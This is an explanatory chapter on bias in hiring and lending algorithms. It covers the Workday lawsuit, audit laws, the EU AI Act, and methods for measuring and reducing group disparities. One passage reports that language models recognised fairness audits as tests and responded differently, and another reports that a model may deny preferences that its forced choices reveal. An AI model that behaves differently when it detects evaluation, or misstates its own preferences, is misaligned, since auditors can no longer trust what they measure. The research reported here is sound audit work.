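The most important American test of how these doctrines apply to hiring software is a lawsuit against Workday, whose software employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley sued in 2023, claiming that Workday's algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

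Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, so the case depends on whether a vendor can be liable. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let it proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated the rejection of applicants, which they used to do themselves, to its software. If that theory succeeds, a vendor can't leave compliance with discrimination law to its customers.

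In June 2026 Lin let further claims go ahead. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California law can apply even to people who live and seek jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. Lin also allowed a claim that the software uses proxies for disability and illness, such as gaps in employment. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

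Workday denies the allegations. It says its tools make no hiring decisions and use only qualifications, not traits such as race, age or disability. If true, that would be a good defense against a claim of disparate treatment, but not against a claim about proxies, because an employment gap can seem relevant to qualifications and also reveal an illness.

Nobody has yet proved that the software disadvantaged anyone. More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim, but on 10 November 2026 Workday asked the court to break up the group. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

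- There is no evidence that the disputed features ever scored most of these people.
- Each employer turns the features on and configures them, and its own recruiters decide whom to reject.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data that Workday and others handed over don't include it.
- Applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

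The comparison between employers is weaker than it sounds, because most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply. A more useful comparison would test whether older applicants fared worse, relative to younger ones, where the features were on, and that requires applicants' ages. A hearing on this request and the plaintiffs' wider class claims is due on 9 March 2027. The Justice Department's opinion concerns Title VII, so it doesn't directly address the age claim, which relies on a separate statute.

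### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the kind of evidence that Mobley's case lacks, though not for age or disability. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers must have an independent auditor test the software each year, publish the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates the same ratio as the four-fifths rule, by sex and by race or ethnicity, but employers don't have to reach 0.8 or any other figure.

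In 2024 Lucas Wright and colleagues reported that they had searched 391 employers' websites and found only 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. The other 373 employers didn't necessarily break the law, because the city's rules exclude software that a recruiter merely considers among other factors. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, so an outsider can't tell an employer who is ignoring the law from one who is exempt.

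Enforcement has also been weak. A New York State Comptroller's audit in December 2025 found that the city's enforcement agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. State auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Mills notes that fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but they deter little if the agency rarely finds violations. This experience suggests that an audit law needs a definition of coverage that outsiders can check and an agency that looks for violations without waiting for complaints.

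### High-risk systems in the EU

European law makes a distinction similar to the American one. Direct discrimination resembles disparate treatment, and indirect discrimination resembles disparate impact. An organisation can justify indirect discrimination only by showing that the practice is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, which is much harder than showing that it is convenient.

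The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for high-risk systems, which include software for hiring, university admissions, credit scoring and eligibility for public benefits. Providers must examine their data for biases that are likely to lead to illegal discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act doesn't specify a fairness criterion, so providers still have to choose one.

Testing for bias often requires information that privacy law restricts, such as ethnicity, religion or health. The Act lets providers of high-risk systems process such data to detect and correct bias, but only if this is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. Providers must also limit access, keep the data from other parties, and delete them once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Sex and age are not in this specially protected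 category, so providers can usually test for bias by sex or age under ordinary data protection rules.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. It also proposed extending the permission to process sensitive data to other AI systems and to the organisations that use them. Providers should confirm the dates in the Act's current consolidated text before relying on the extra time.

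### What to document

The exact duties vary, but a builder who keeps the following records will have most of what a court or regulator is likely to request. Under the AI Act, providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a high-risk system goes on the market.

1. The system's purpose and target, with evidence that the target matters for the decision. For a hiring model, this means evidence that a higher score goes with better work.
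2. Every variable the system uses, why it is there and which protected characteristics it might stand in for.
3. The number of people from each group who entered and passed each stage, with the ratio and a significance test.
4. The alternatives considered before launch, with each one's accuracy and impact, and the reason for the final choice. In the US, a lawyer should review any reason that refers to race or sex.
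5. Where information about protected characteristics came from, why other data would not do, who could see it and when it will be deleted.
6. Which version and settings each customer used, whether the software scored a given applicant, and whether a person reviewed the result. Workday and its accusers are still arguing over these facts.
7. The places where the organisation uses the system, the laws that apply there and the date on which somebody last checked them.

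## Measuring whether a group is disadvantaged

A system's operator has to find out how it treats each group in practice, and there are two main ways to do this. The first, an outcome comparison, is to wait until the outcomes of real cases are known and compare the groups' error rates, as ProPublica did with COMPAS. The second, a paired audit, is to submit two cases that are identical except for a group signal, such as a name, and compare the decisions.

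### Real outcomes or matched pairs

Paired audits and outcome comparisons can produce different results for the same system. Suppose hiring software rejects everyone with an employment gap of more than a year, although such gaps do not predict how well people work. Of 1,000 women who would do the job well, 300 have a gap, compared with 100 of 1,000 equally capable men. A paired audit that swaps women's names for men's finds no difference, because the software does not use names. An outcome comparison finds false negative rates of 30% for women and 10% for men.

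However, selective labels would make that comparison difficult, because the employer has no outcomes for the people it rejected. A paired audit avoids this problem. If two applications differ only in the name and receive different decisions, the name changed the decision, whichever decision was right.

| | Outcome comparison | Paired audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | Real cases with known outcomes, each person's group, and enough people in each group | Access to the system, and realistic cases with a believable group signal |
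| What it can show | Which group suffers more errors, whatever the cause | Whether the signal itself changes the decision |
| What it can miss | The cause of a gap, and errors among people whose outcomes nobody knows | Harm through proxies, such as employment gaps |

A paired audit is better at detecting what US law calls disparate treatment, while comparing results for real applicants is better at detecting disparate impact, so an employer who wants to check for both needs both kinds of evidence.

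### When nobody recorded the group

Many organisations don't know their customers' ethnicity. They can ask, but some people won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest. In the United States, the usual substitute is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which estimates the probability that a person belongs to each racial group from their surname and where they live. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) describes how the method spread from health research to fair-lending audits. Its formula is:

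P(race given surname and area) ∝ P(race given surname) × P(area given race)

For example, suppose there are only two groups, and half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are White. A neighbourhood is home to 4 in every 10,000 of the country's Black people and 1 in every 10,000 of its White people. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by the proportion of that group living in the neighbourhood gives a ratio of 0.5 × 4 to 0.5 × 1, or 4 to 1, so someone with that surname who lives there has an 80% probability of being Black.

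The formula assumes that surname and location are unrelated within each racial group. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026), which describes a working system built on BISG, states that this assumption is likely to be false in practice. *STRATA* (2025) reports that BISG misclassified 15.1% of voters in Florida and often classifies members of minorities in affluent neighbourhoods as White. The paper also cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured approval gap by up to 43%.

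Analysts can reduce the distortion by keeping the probabilities instead of assigning everyone to their most likely group. But weighting people by these probabilities can also hide a gap. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants share the surname and neighbourhood in the example, and 800 are Black and 200 White. The lender approves 400 of the Black applicants (50%) and 140 of the White ones (70%). Weighting counts every applicant as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a White person, so it estimates an approval rate of 54% for both groups. It misses the 20-point gap because it can only detect differences between people with different surnames or neighbourhoods.

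*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) therefore replaces weighting with a different estimator. *ℓBISG* (2026) recommends another correction, called BIRDiE. Few countries publish tables of surnames by race, but the ℓBISG method needs only lists of names associated with each group. Even with these improvements, the estimates are meant for measuring gaps across many people and are too unreliable for decisions about one person. They also don't help with characteristics such as disability, which names and addresses reveal little about.

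### When a group is small

A gap in a small group may be due to chance, and groups get smaller when an auditor looks at combinations such as older Black women. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, calculated how extreme a result has to be before it counts as evidence. If a system refuses 30% of people overall, a group of 10 needs at least 6 refusals to count as evidence. If it refuses 90%, even a group in which everyone was refused must have at least 35 people, because chance alone would refuse all 35 about 2.5% of the time (0.9<sup>35</sup>), and all members of a smaller group more often.

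Ferrara and colleagues use a standard large-sample test when the group and everyone else each have at least 30 refusals and 30 acceptances. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method, which stays reliable with small numbers. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) builds on this to give each group a score, which is the part of its gap that chance can't plausibly explain. For example, a 12-point gap with a 95% confidence interval from 3 to 21 gets a score of 3, while a 20-point gap with an interval from −5 to 45 gets a score of 0.

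A score of 0 doesn't mean the system treats the group fairly. In a group of 5, even a large gap could easily be due to luck, so readers learn almost nothing from a finding of "no significant difference". An auditor can give them more information by publishing the group's size and the range of gaps consistent with the data, and by combining several months of cases if the system hasn't changed. A paired audit can also help, because the auditor can invent as many cases as the test requires.

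### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of applicants

The paired audit comes from research in which economists sent human employers fictitious job applications under different names. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied it to fourteen language models in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*. They took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the US and created four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. Each model acted as a hiring manager, saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a telephone interview.

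The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from May 2023, gave both applicants the same answer in 22,628 of the 24,024 pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the applicant with the White name, and in 443 only the one with the Black name. The gap in interview rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

McNemar's test shows whether such a gap could be luck. It uses only the pairs with different answers, because the others contribute nothing to the gap. If race made no difference, these 1,396 pairs should split about evenly. With b pairs favouring one group and c favouring the other, the statistic is

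(|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If there were no real difference, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time, so 186 is very strong evidence of a difference. The test does not account for the possibility that the four pairs for the same advertisement resemble each other, so Gao and colleagues also calculated a confidence interval by resampling whole advertisements. It ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points.

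GPT-3.5-turbo accepted about 91% of applicants, rejecting roughly 10.1% of those with Black names and 7.9% of those with White names. This 2.12-point gap means that a Black name raised the risk of rejection by more than a quarter. The bias was at least as large as in a 2022 experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters, who sent about 83,000 applications to large US companies. Gao and colleagues give the gap among human employers as 1.6 points after adjusting for employer and occupation, while *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites 2.1 points.

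Later models leaned the other way or showed no clear preference. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | Only the White name accepted | Only the Black name accepted | Gap by race (points) | Gap by gender (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 953 | 443 | 2.12 for White names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 1,099 | 1,183 | 0.35 for Black names (not significant) | 5.80 for women |
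| GPT-4o-mini (2024) | 381 | 527 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 1,460 | 2,183 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (2025) | 985 | 1,234 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 871 | 904 | 0.14 for Black names (not significant) | 0.11 for men (not significant) |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 511 | 895 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

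None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, although two of those results were weak enough to be due to chance, given how many models the researchers tested. The gender audit covered thirteen of the fourteen models, using 48,048 pairs for each. Ten of the twelve later models it covered favoured women.

For GPT-5.4-mini, McNemar's test finds no significant difference by race (statistic 0.58). The confidence interval excludes a gap of more than about 0.5 points in favour of Black names or 0.2 points in favour of White names. But the model still gave different answers in 1,775 pairs, or 7.4%, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. Some of these differences may be random variation between runs. Others may occur because particular names still affect the decision, in ways that cancel out between the two races.

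Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal was caused by post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after it has learned from large amounts of text. On their account, early models repeated the bias in that text, later ones overcorrected, and the newest are closer to neutral. This is plausible, but the audit didn't test it. The audit included only one model from 2023 and didn't compare any model before and after post-training. Two Llama models released four months apart also had very different gaps, of 3.01 and 0.16 points.

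The design limits how far the results apply to real recruitment. Every model received the same prompt, so an employer's own instructions might produce a different gap. Only names indicated ethnicity and gender, whereas real applications also reveal them through languages, clubs and past jobs. The models could answer only yes or no, which hides any effect too small to change the decision. The researchers switched off the models' reasoning, which an employer might leave on. Acceptance rates ranged from 13% to 91% across the models, so a gap of one point doesn't mean the same thing for all of them.

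### Different outputs, different verdicts

Relying on a yes-or-no answer is a serious limitation. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four newer models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India, changing the qualifications in controlled steps. When they removed three required qualifications, Nemotron-3-Ultra gave lower scores out of 100 for all 14 jobs, but shortlisted candidates less often for only 2. A name could easily change the score, too, without changing the yes-or-no answer.

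Roy and colleagues also varied the names and found no significant overall difference between surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which the constitution protects, and other surnames. In a separate test of names common among five ethnic groups in the US, 29 comparisons showed significant differences, all for Nemotron. Nemotron's median score for the same surgeon's résumé was 78 with Hispanic men's names and 85 with South Asian women's names. The other three models showed no significant differences. This doesn't contradict the June audit, because each group had only 40 names, too few to reliably detect a gap of one or two points.

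Asking a model about pay instead of interviews can reverse the apparent bias. Keita and colleagues made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, with the same work history, education and skills but different names, pronouns, memberships and descriptive words. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. GPT-4o-mini, which favored women for interviews in the audit by Gao and colleagues, estimated $899 more for men in the recruiter role.

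Part of the pay gap came from the descriptions, since the men's versions used words like "decisive" and the women's used words like "empathetic". The researchers then gave both versions the same descriptions in a further test of 300 résumés. In the recruiter role, a man's name, title and pronouns still raised the pay estimate in three of four models, but in the senior role they did so in only one. An employer that uses a model to shortlist people and to suggest their pay should audit the two outputs separately.

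Evidence on more recent models is reassuring about bias from names alone. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. To check that their method could find bias, they added artificial gaps to the triage rankings. The method measured a gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero. The study therefore gives good evidence against large gaps but weaker evidence against small ones.

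The order of the candidates mattered about as much as the largest effect of race or gender. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 places when a model ranked four people. An auditor who always lists the White candidate first would mistake this effect for racial bias, so audits have to vary the order.

Models can also detect when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed a model four identical applications with different names, it always ranked them equal, and in 89% of cases it described the request, unprompted, as a test of fairness or bias. It did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't measure how it treats race. Mixing applications of different quality produced usable rankings and reduced the unprompted descriptions to 2% of cases. Gao and colleagues showed the model one applicant at a time, which also keeps both halves of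 a pair from appearing together.

### Exchange rates between lives

Some researchers test a model's values directly, independently of any particular decision. *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) makes models choose between outcomes and estimates the value they appear to assign to each one. The method has four steps.

1. Show the model two outcomes, such as saving a certain number of lives in one country or in another, and make it choose A or B. Repeat the question with the order reversed.
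2. Fit a utility to each outcome so that differences in utility predict how often the model chooses one over the other. Each utility has an average, μ, and a variance, σ², which allows for inconsistent choices. The predicted probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>) / √(σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.
3. For each country, fit a curve that relates utility to the number of lives, N: U(N) = a ln(N) + b.
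4. Find the numbers of lives in two countries that give equal utility. Their ratio is the exchange rate.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the forced choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o implied trading roughly 10 American lives for 1 Japanese life. They add that asking the model directly about this preference may produce a denial, so large numbers of forced choices can expose a pattern that a direct question would miss.

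However, an exchange rate of 10 to 1 may mean either that a model strongly favours one nationality or that its utilities depend little on how many people are involved. Suppose the utility of N lives is ln(N) + 1 for Americans and ln(N) + 3.3 for Japanese people. One Japanese life has a utility of 3.3, and it takes about 10 American lives to match it, because ln(10) is about 2.3. If the model were twice as sensitive to numbers, so that both formulas started with 2 ln(N), one Japanese life would still have a utility of 3.3, but about 3 American lives would match it.

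### The same model on a different task

Mazeika and colleagues treated these values as properties of the model and found that they varied little with the wording, the language or the labels on the options. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) tested whether the values also remain stable when the task changes. They collected over 1.2 million choices from five models, which either answered a bare question or had to choose while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script.

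The order of preferences was broadly similar across the five settings, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 over 50 outcomes, but the exchange rates between outcomes changed. The researchers calculated each rate by dividing one outcome's utility by another's, measuring both from a baseline of "no change". For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. For money and human life, the highest was 1.89 times the lowest, so the apparent price of a life could nearly double depending on the task.

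The 2.47 figure compares the two most extreme of five settings, but the average difference between two settings was 1.55-fold. Dividing utilities is also a simpler calculation than the one Mazeika and colleagues used, and GPT-4o wasn't among the models tested. The result therefore doesn't mean that GPT-4o's rate of 10 American lives would become 25 in a news article, but it is good reason to doubt that any such number describes a model in general.

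A second experiment, in which the models compared countries, shows that these shifts are more than noise. For one Llama model, changing the task significantly altered 37% of the comparisons. Rewording the question altered 10%, and changing the randomness setting altered 5%, about what chance would produce. All five models favoured richer countries more than their average when answering the bare question, and poorer countries more than their average when writing a video script, so the bare question was not a neutral midpoint.

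An audit in one setting is therefore weak evidence about another. A company that buys a screening tool should test it with its own instructions, job descriptions and output format, and test it again when any of these changes. It probably doesn't need to try every wording, since Vohra and Ravikiran also found that rephrasing their instructions made almost no difference. Tests of abstract values, such as asking a model to choose between lives in two countries, are useful for finding groups that the model might treat worse, but they are little help in predicting who will get an interview.

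### How an audit can mislead

Even a large audit can give the wrong answer if the groups it compares differ in other relevant ways. When Vohra and Ravikiran tested new wordings on part of their data, Black applicants seemed to be rated 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale. But the Black names in that part of the data happened to be on weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, against 3.39 for the comparison group. When the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the difference shrank to 0.01. The equivalent precaution in an outcome comparison is to compare people who applied for the same job in the same period.

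Running many tests makes false alarms more likely. If fourteen models are all unbiased and an auditor tests each at the usual 5% level, there is a 51% chance that at least one will look biased (1 − 0.95<sup>14</sup>). Gao and colleagues therefore divided 5% by 14, which gives a threshold of about 0.36%. At that threshold, the results for Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast were no longer significant. Keita and colleagues ran 555 tests for each role, enough to produce about 28 false alarms if no real differences existed, and used a correction that limits the expected share of findings that are false. Stricter thresholds also miss more real gaps, so it helps to name the most important comparison before collecting data.

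Averages can hide harm to a subgroup. Suppose four groups of equal size apply for a job, and a model invites 60% of White men and Black women to interview but only 40% of White women and Black men. The interview rate is then 50% for both Black and White applicants, and for both men and women, so separate audits of race and gender would find no difference. Something similar may happen in practice. Keita and colleagues cite a study of about 361,000 résumés in which a GPT model gave women higher scores but Black men lower ones. Auditors should therefore check combinations of characteristics, with enough cases of each combination.

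Finally, a system can treat groups equally and still perform its task poorly. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pairs of résumés in which one candidate had all of the other's relevant qualifications and up to three more. It also used equally qualified pairs that differed in signals of race or gender, for which the right answer was to choose neither. Llama-3.3-70B was one of the models without a significant racial gap in the audit by Gao and colleagues. For software engineering jobs in this test, it correctly declined to choose in 96% of the equal pairs but identified the better candidate in only 72% of the unequal pairs, mostly because it declined to choose there too. Across all the jobs, it identified the better candidate only 44% to 50% of the time when the two differed by a single qualification.

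A score that ignores qualifications can disadvantage a group. If 60% of one group's applicants and 40% of another's are qualified, software that picks people at random will select both groups at the same rate and pass any paired audit, but a larger share of the first group will miss out on jobs they could have done well. An auditor should therefore also test whether better candidates get higher scores. Castleman and colleagues' method can test this without hiring records, although real applicants rarely differ as clearly as the method assumes. On résumés taken from an online forum, the models identified the better candidate less often, by 9 percentage points on average.

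## Reducing disadvantage in a scoring system

When an audit shows that a scoring system disadvantages a group, the builder can change the training data, the training procedure or the way the organisation turns scores into decisions. These remedies don't change what the system predicts, so they won't repair one that predicts the wrong thing, such as the American healthcare software that predicted cost. Chatbots trained on people's preferences need other remedies, such as MaxMin-RLHF.

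### Why deleting the sensitive variable often fails

The most obvious remedy is to remove group membership from the data the system uses. In an invented example, a company's managers have shortlisted 60% of applicants from group A but only 30% of equally qualified applicants from group B. The company takes the records of 1,000 applicants from each group, deletes the group variable but keeps each applicant's home district, and trains a model on them. In group A, 80% of applicants live in the south, and in group B, 80% live in the north.

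The managers therefore shortlisted 36% of northerners (0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60%) and 54% of southerners. If the model's only input is the district and it shortlists everyone with a predicted chance above 50%, it will take all the southerners and none of the northerners, which means 80% of group A and 20% of group B. The gap between the groups has doubled from 30 percentage points to 60, although group membership was not an input.

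Deleting the district as well would solve the problem here, but real applications contain many such clues. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) added membership in a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. Language models favoured applicants linked to two historically Black colleges over those linked to two mostly White universities. A college may also suggest prestige or region, but the gap shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, so race probably played a part.

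A builder can check whether the remaining variables still reveal people's group by training a second model to predict group from them. If its predictions are accurate, the scoring system has access to the same information.

### Before training: reweighting

Reweighting makes some past cases count for more than others, so that group and label are no longer related in the training data. Each case gets the weight

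w(group, label) = P(group) × P(label) / P(group, label)

The numerator is how common the combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is how common it actually is. In the hiring example, each group makes up half of the applicants, and the managers shortlisted 45% of all applicants. Shortlisted members of group A are 30% of all applicants, so their weight is 0.5 × 0.45 / 0.30 = 0.75.

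| | Applicants | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, shortlisted | 600 | 0.75 | 450 |
| Group A, rejected | 400 | 1.375 | 550 |
| Group B, shortlisted | 300 | 1.5 | 450 |
| Group B, rejected | 700 | 0.79 | 550 |

Both groups and both districts now have a weighted shortlisting rate of 45%, so scoring southerners higher no longer improves the model's performance in training. Amsterdam used reweighting on its welfare screening model.

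The method treats the whole gap between groups as a bias to remove, which is right in this example because the applicants were equally qualified. But if the labels accurately recorded who repaid a loan, reweighting would make the model overestimate one group's chance of repaying and underestimate the other's. Reweighting also doesn't guarantee equal selection rates. If managers reward a degree that more people in group A hold, the model can still learn to favour that degree.

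### During training: a fairness constraint

Ordinary training looks for the model with the fewest errors. Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, describe two ways to add fairness to that objective:

- minimise error, subject to gap ≤ τ
- minimise error + λ × gap

The gap can be any difference between groups that the builder wants to limit, such as a difference in false positive rates. The builder chooses either τ, the largest gap allowed, or λ, the weight on the gap. The invented figures below show how the choice affects the result.

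| Model | Error | Gap | Error + 0.2 × gap | Error + 1 × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 12 points | 12.4 | 22 |
| Y | 11% | 5 points | 12.0 | 16 |
| Z | 14% | 1 point | 14.2 | 15 |

A limit of 5 points leads to model Y, and so does a λ of 0.2. A λ of 1 leads to model Z, because it means accepting up to one more point of error to close the gap by one point. No statistical test can determine the right λ, so the builder should ask the people affected about such trade-offs.

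Real training has to search through far more than three models. A common algorithm, exponentiated gradient reduction, trains a model, measures the gap, raises the penalty if the gap is too large, and repeats. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) found in experiments that this took about ten times as long as ordinary training. But the finished model can score new applicants without information about their group, because only training requires it.

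### After training: group thresholds

The builder can also leave the model unchanged and use a different pass mark for each group. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro analysed this method in 2016 as a way to equalise error rates. In an invented example, a lender scores 900 applicants from each group and approves anyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying.

| Score | Chance of repaying | Group A | Group B |
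|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| Middle | 40% | 100 | 300 |
| Low | 10% | 400 | 500 |

In group A, 400 people would repay, and 320 of them have high scores, so 80% of good borrowers get a loan. In group B, 250 people would repay, but only 80 of them (32%) have high scores. If the lender lowers group B's threshold to 40%, the middle scorers also get loans, and 200 of the group's 250 good borrowers (80%) get one.

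The change gives loans to 120 more people who will repay and 180 more who won't. The share of correct decisions across both groups falls from 80.6% to 77.2%. Approvals also become less reliable in group B, where only half of the borrowers repay, compared with 80% in group A.

This example equalises only the share of good borrowers who get loans. Equalising the false positive rate too, which is the share of bad borrowers who get loans, usually requires some random decisions. The full method plots both rates for every possible threshold in each group and finds the least costly pair of rates that every group can reach. If a group can only reach that pair by mixing two thresholds, the software picks one of them at random for each applicant.

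### How the methods compare

Group thresholds performed best in the largest comparison. Cruz and Hardt trained 11,000 models, mostly on US census data, to predict outcomes such as income, employment and health insurance. They measured the gap between groups as the largest difference in either true or false positive rates between any two groups. For income, the most accurate model had a gap of 38 percentage points across four racial groups, and 16 points when they included only Black and White people.

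They then took the most accurate model for each task and adjusted its thresholds. On data that the models had not seen, this matched or beat every other method at every size of gap. If another method reached a gap of 5 points, for example, adjusting the thresholds could reach the same gap with at least equal accuracy, within the margin of error. For three of the five census tasks, the best starting model came from a method designed to increase fairness, apparently because it also produced more accurate scores. The result applies to data in tables and may not hold for images or text.

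Angelozzi and Arcolezi also found that adjusting decisions after training worked best overall. They trained models on artificial records, which imitate real ones but contain enough random noise to protect people's privacy, and tested the models on real records.

| Method | Effect on gaps | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Clear fall in selection-rate gaps, less in true-positive-rate gaps | Moderate loss |
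| Rewriting the data to hide the group | Often close to zero | Large loss, and training sometimes failed |
| Fairness constraint | Limited fall | Little loss |
| Adjusting decisions after training | Often the largest fall for the accuracy lost | Small to moderate loss |

The comparison may overstate the last method's advantage, because the researchers tuned it on real records but tuned the other methods only on artificial ones. Fairness constraints did better in the census experiments, where they beat the methods that alter the training data. A builder should therefore try several methods on the system's own data and set some cases aside for the final test.

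### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Disparate-impact claims in the US can depend on whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. One often does, because two models can make the same number of errors but on different people. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that a developer who makes some effort can almost certainly find a less discriminatory model, though finding the least discriminatory one is difficult.

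In *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025) found that choosing at random among about equally accurate models gives a much less fair result than deliberately searching for the fairest. They also found that tolerating a slightly higher error rate gives a company many more models to choose from, but that with enough data, the average model loses about as much accuracy as the company allows. A company that allows a 1-point loss of accuracy should expect to lose about 1 point.

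In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024) trained up to 100 versions of a model, changing only the random sample of data or the random starting number. They chose the version with the smallest gap in selection rates and measured it on new data. The table gives the results for the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict who earns over $50,000 a year. Usefulness here is the true positive rate minus a penalty for false positives.

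| Model and what varied | Change in gap (points) | Change in usefulness (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, data sample | −4.5 | −1.1 (not significant) |
| Logistic regression, data sample | −1.7 | −1.9 |
| Random forest, data sample | −1.0 | +1.2 |
| Random forest, starting number | −0.6 | +1.3 |

The gaps shrank modestly on new data for every type of model, and the random forests even became more useful. On a smaller dataset of German borrowers, where the gap was already tiny, the search produced no significant improvement.

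Laufer and colleagues show that when groups differ, accuracy and equal selection rates are incompatible only for very accurate models. Take two groups of 1,000 people, with 600 qualified in one and 300 in the other. Somebody who knew exactly who was qualified could equalise selection rates by selecting all 900 and adding 300 unqualified people from the second group. The true positive rate would be 100% and the false positive rate 27%, a difference of 73 points. The difference is only 60 points for a model that selects 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified people, so a fairer rule that is at least as useful exists in principle, though finding it may require information that no real model has.

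It is hard to prove that a particular model is a better alternative, because anyone with the old data can write a rule that memorises the right answers and looks perfectly accurate and perfectly fair. Laufer and colleagues therefore want courts to ask how a model is likely to perform on new people. Their definition requires overall accuracy at least as high as the original model's and a significantly smaller gap between groups. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) requires the alternative to be at least as accurate for each group, and provides a statistical test of whether any such model exists.

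Even an honest search can miss the best model. When Laufer and colleagues searched among random forests, the model they chose had the smallest gap on new data only 30% to 37% of the time. A company's rejection of a fairer model is therefore weak evidence of bad faith.

The company also has to know when to stop. Hays, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, calculate a limit on what further training could achieve. After t models, the chance that the next one beats the best so far is at most

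1 − ((t − 1)/0.05 + 1)<sup>−1/(t − 1)</sup>

with 95% confidence. After 60 models this is 11%. If the best model has a gap of 5 points, the next one can improve it by 5 points at most, so the expected gain is below 0.6 points. After 1,000 models it is below 0.05 points.

In tests on income, employment and mortgage data, the actual gains became tiny much sooner. After about the sixtieth model, each new one brought an improvement of only hundredths of a percent. A company that gets such a result can stop retraining, but it has only tried models from one training procedure. Using different variables or a different target might still reduce the gap much more.

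### Prompts that ask a language model to be fair

An employer that uses a language model to screen applicants often can't retrain it, so the easiest remedy is to change the instructions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) tested two changes on seven models from 2023 and 2024. One was to ask the model for reasons, and the other was to tell it to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by evaluating everyone fairly. With the ordinary prompt, the models were about 14% more likely to hire women than men with identical résumés, but most recommended lower pay for women.

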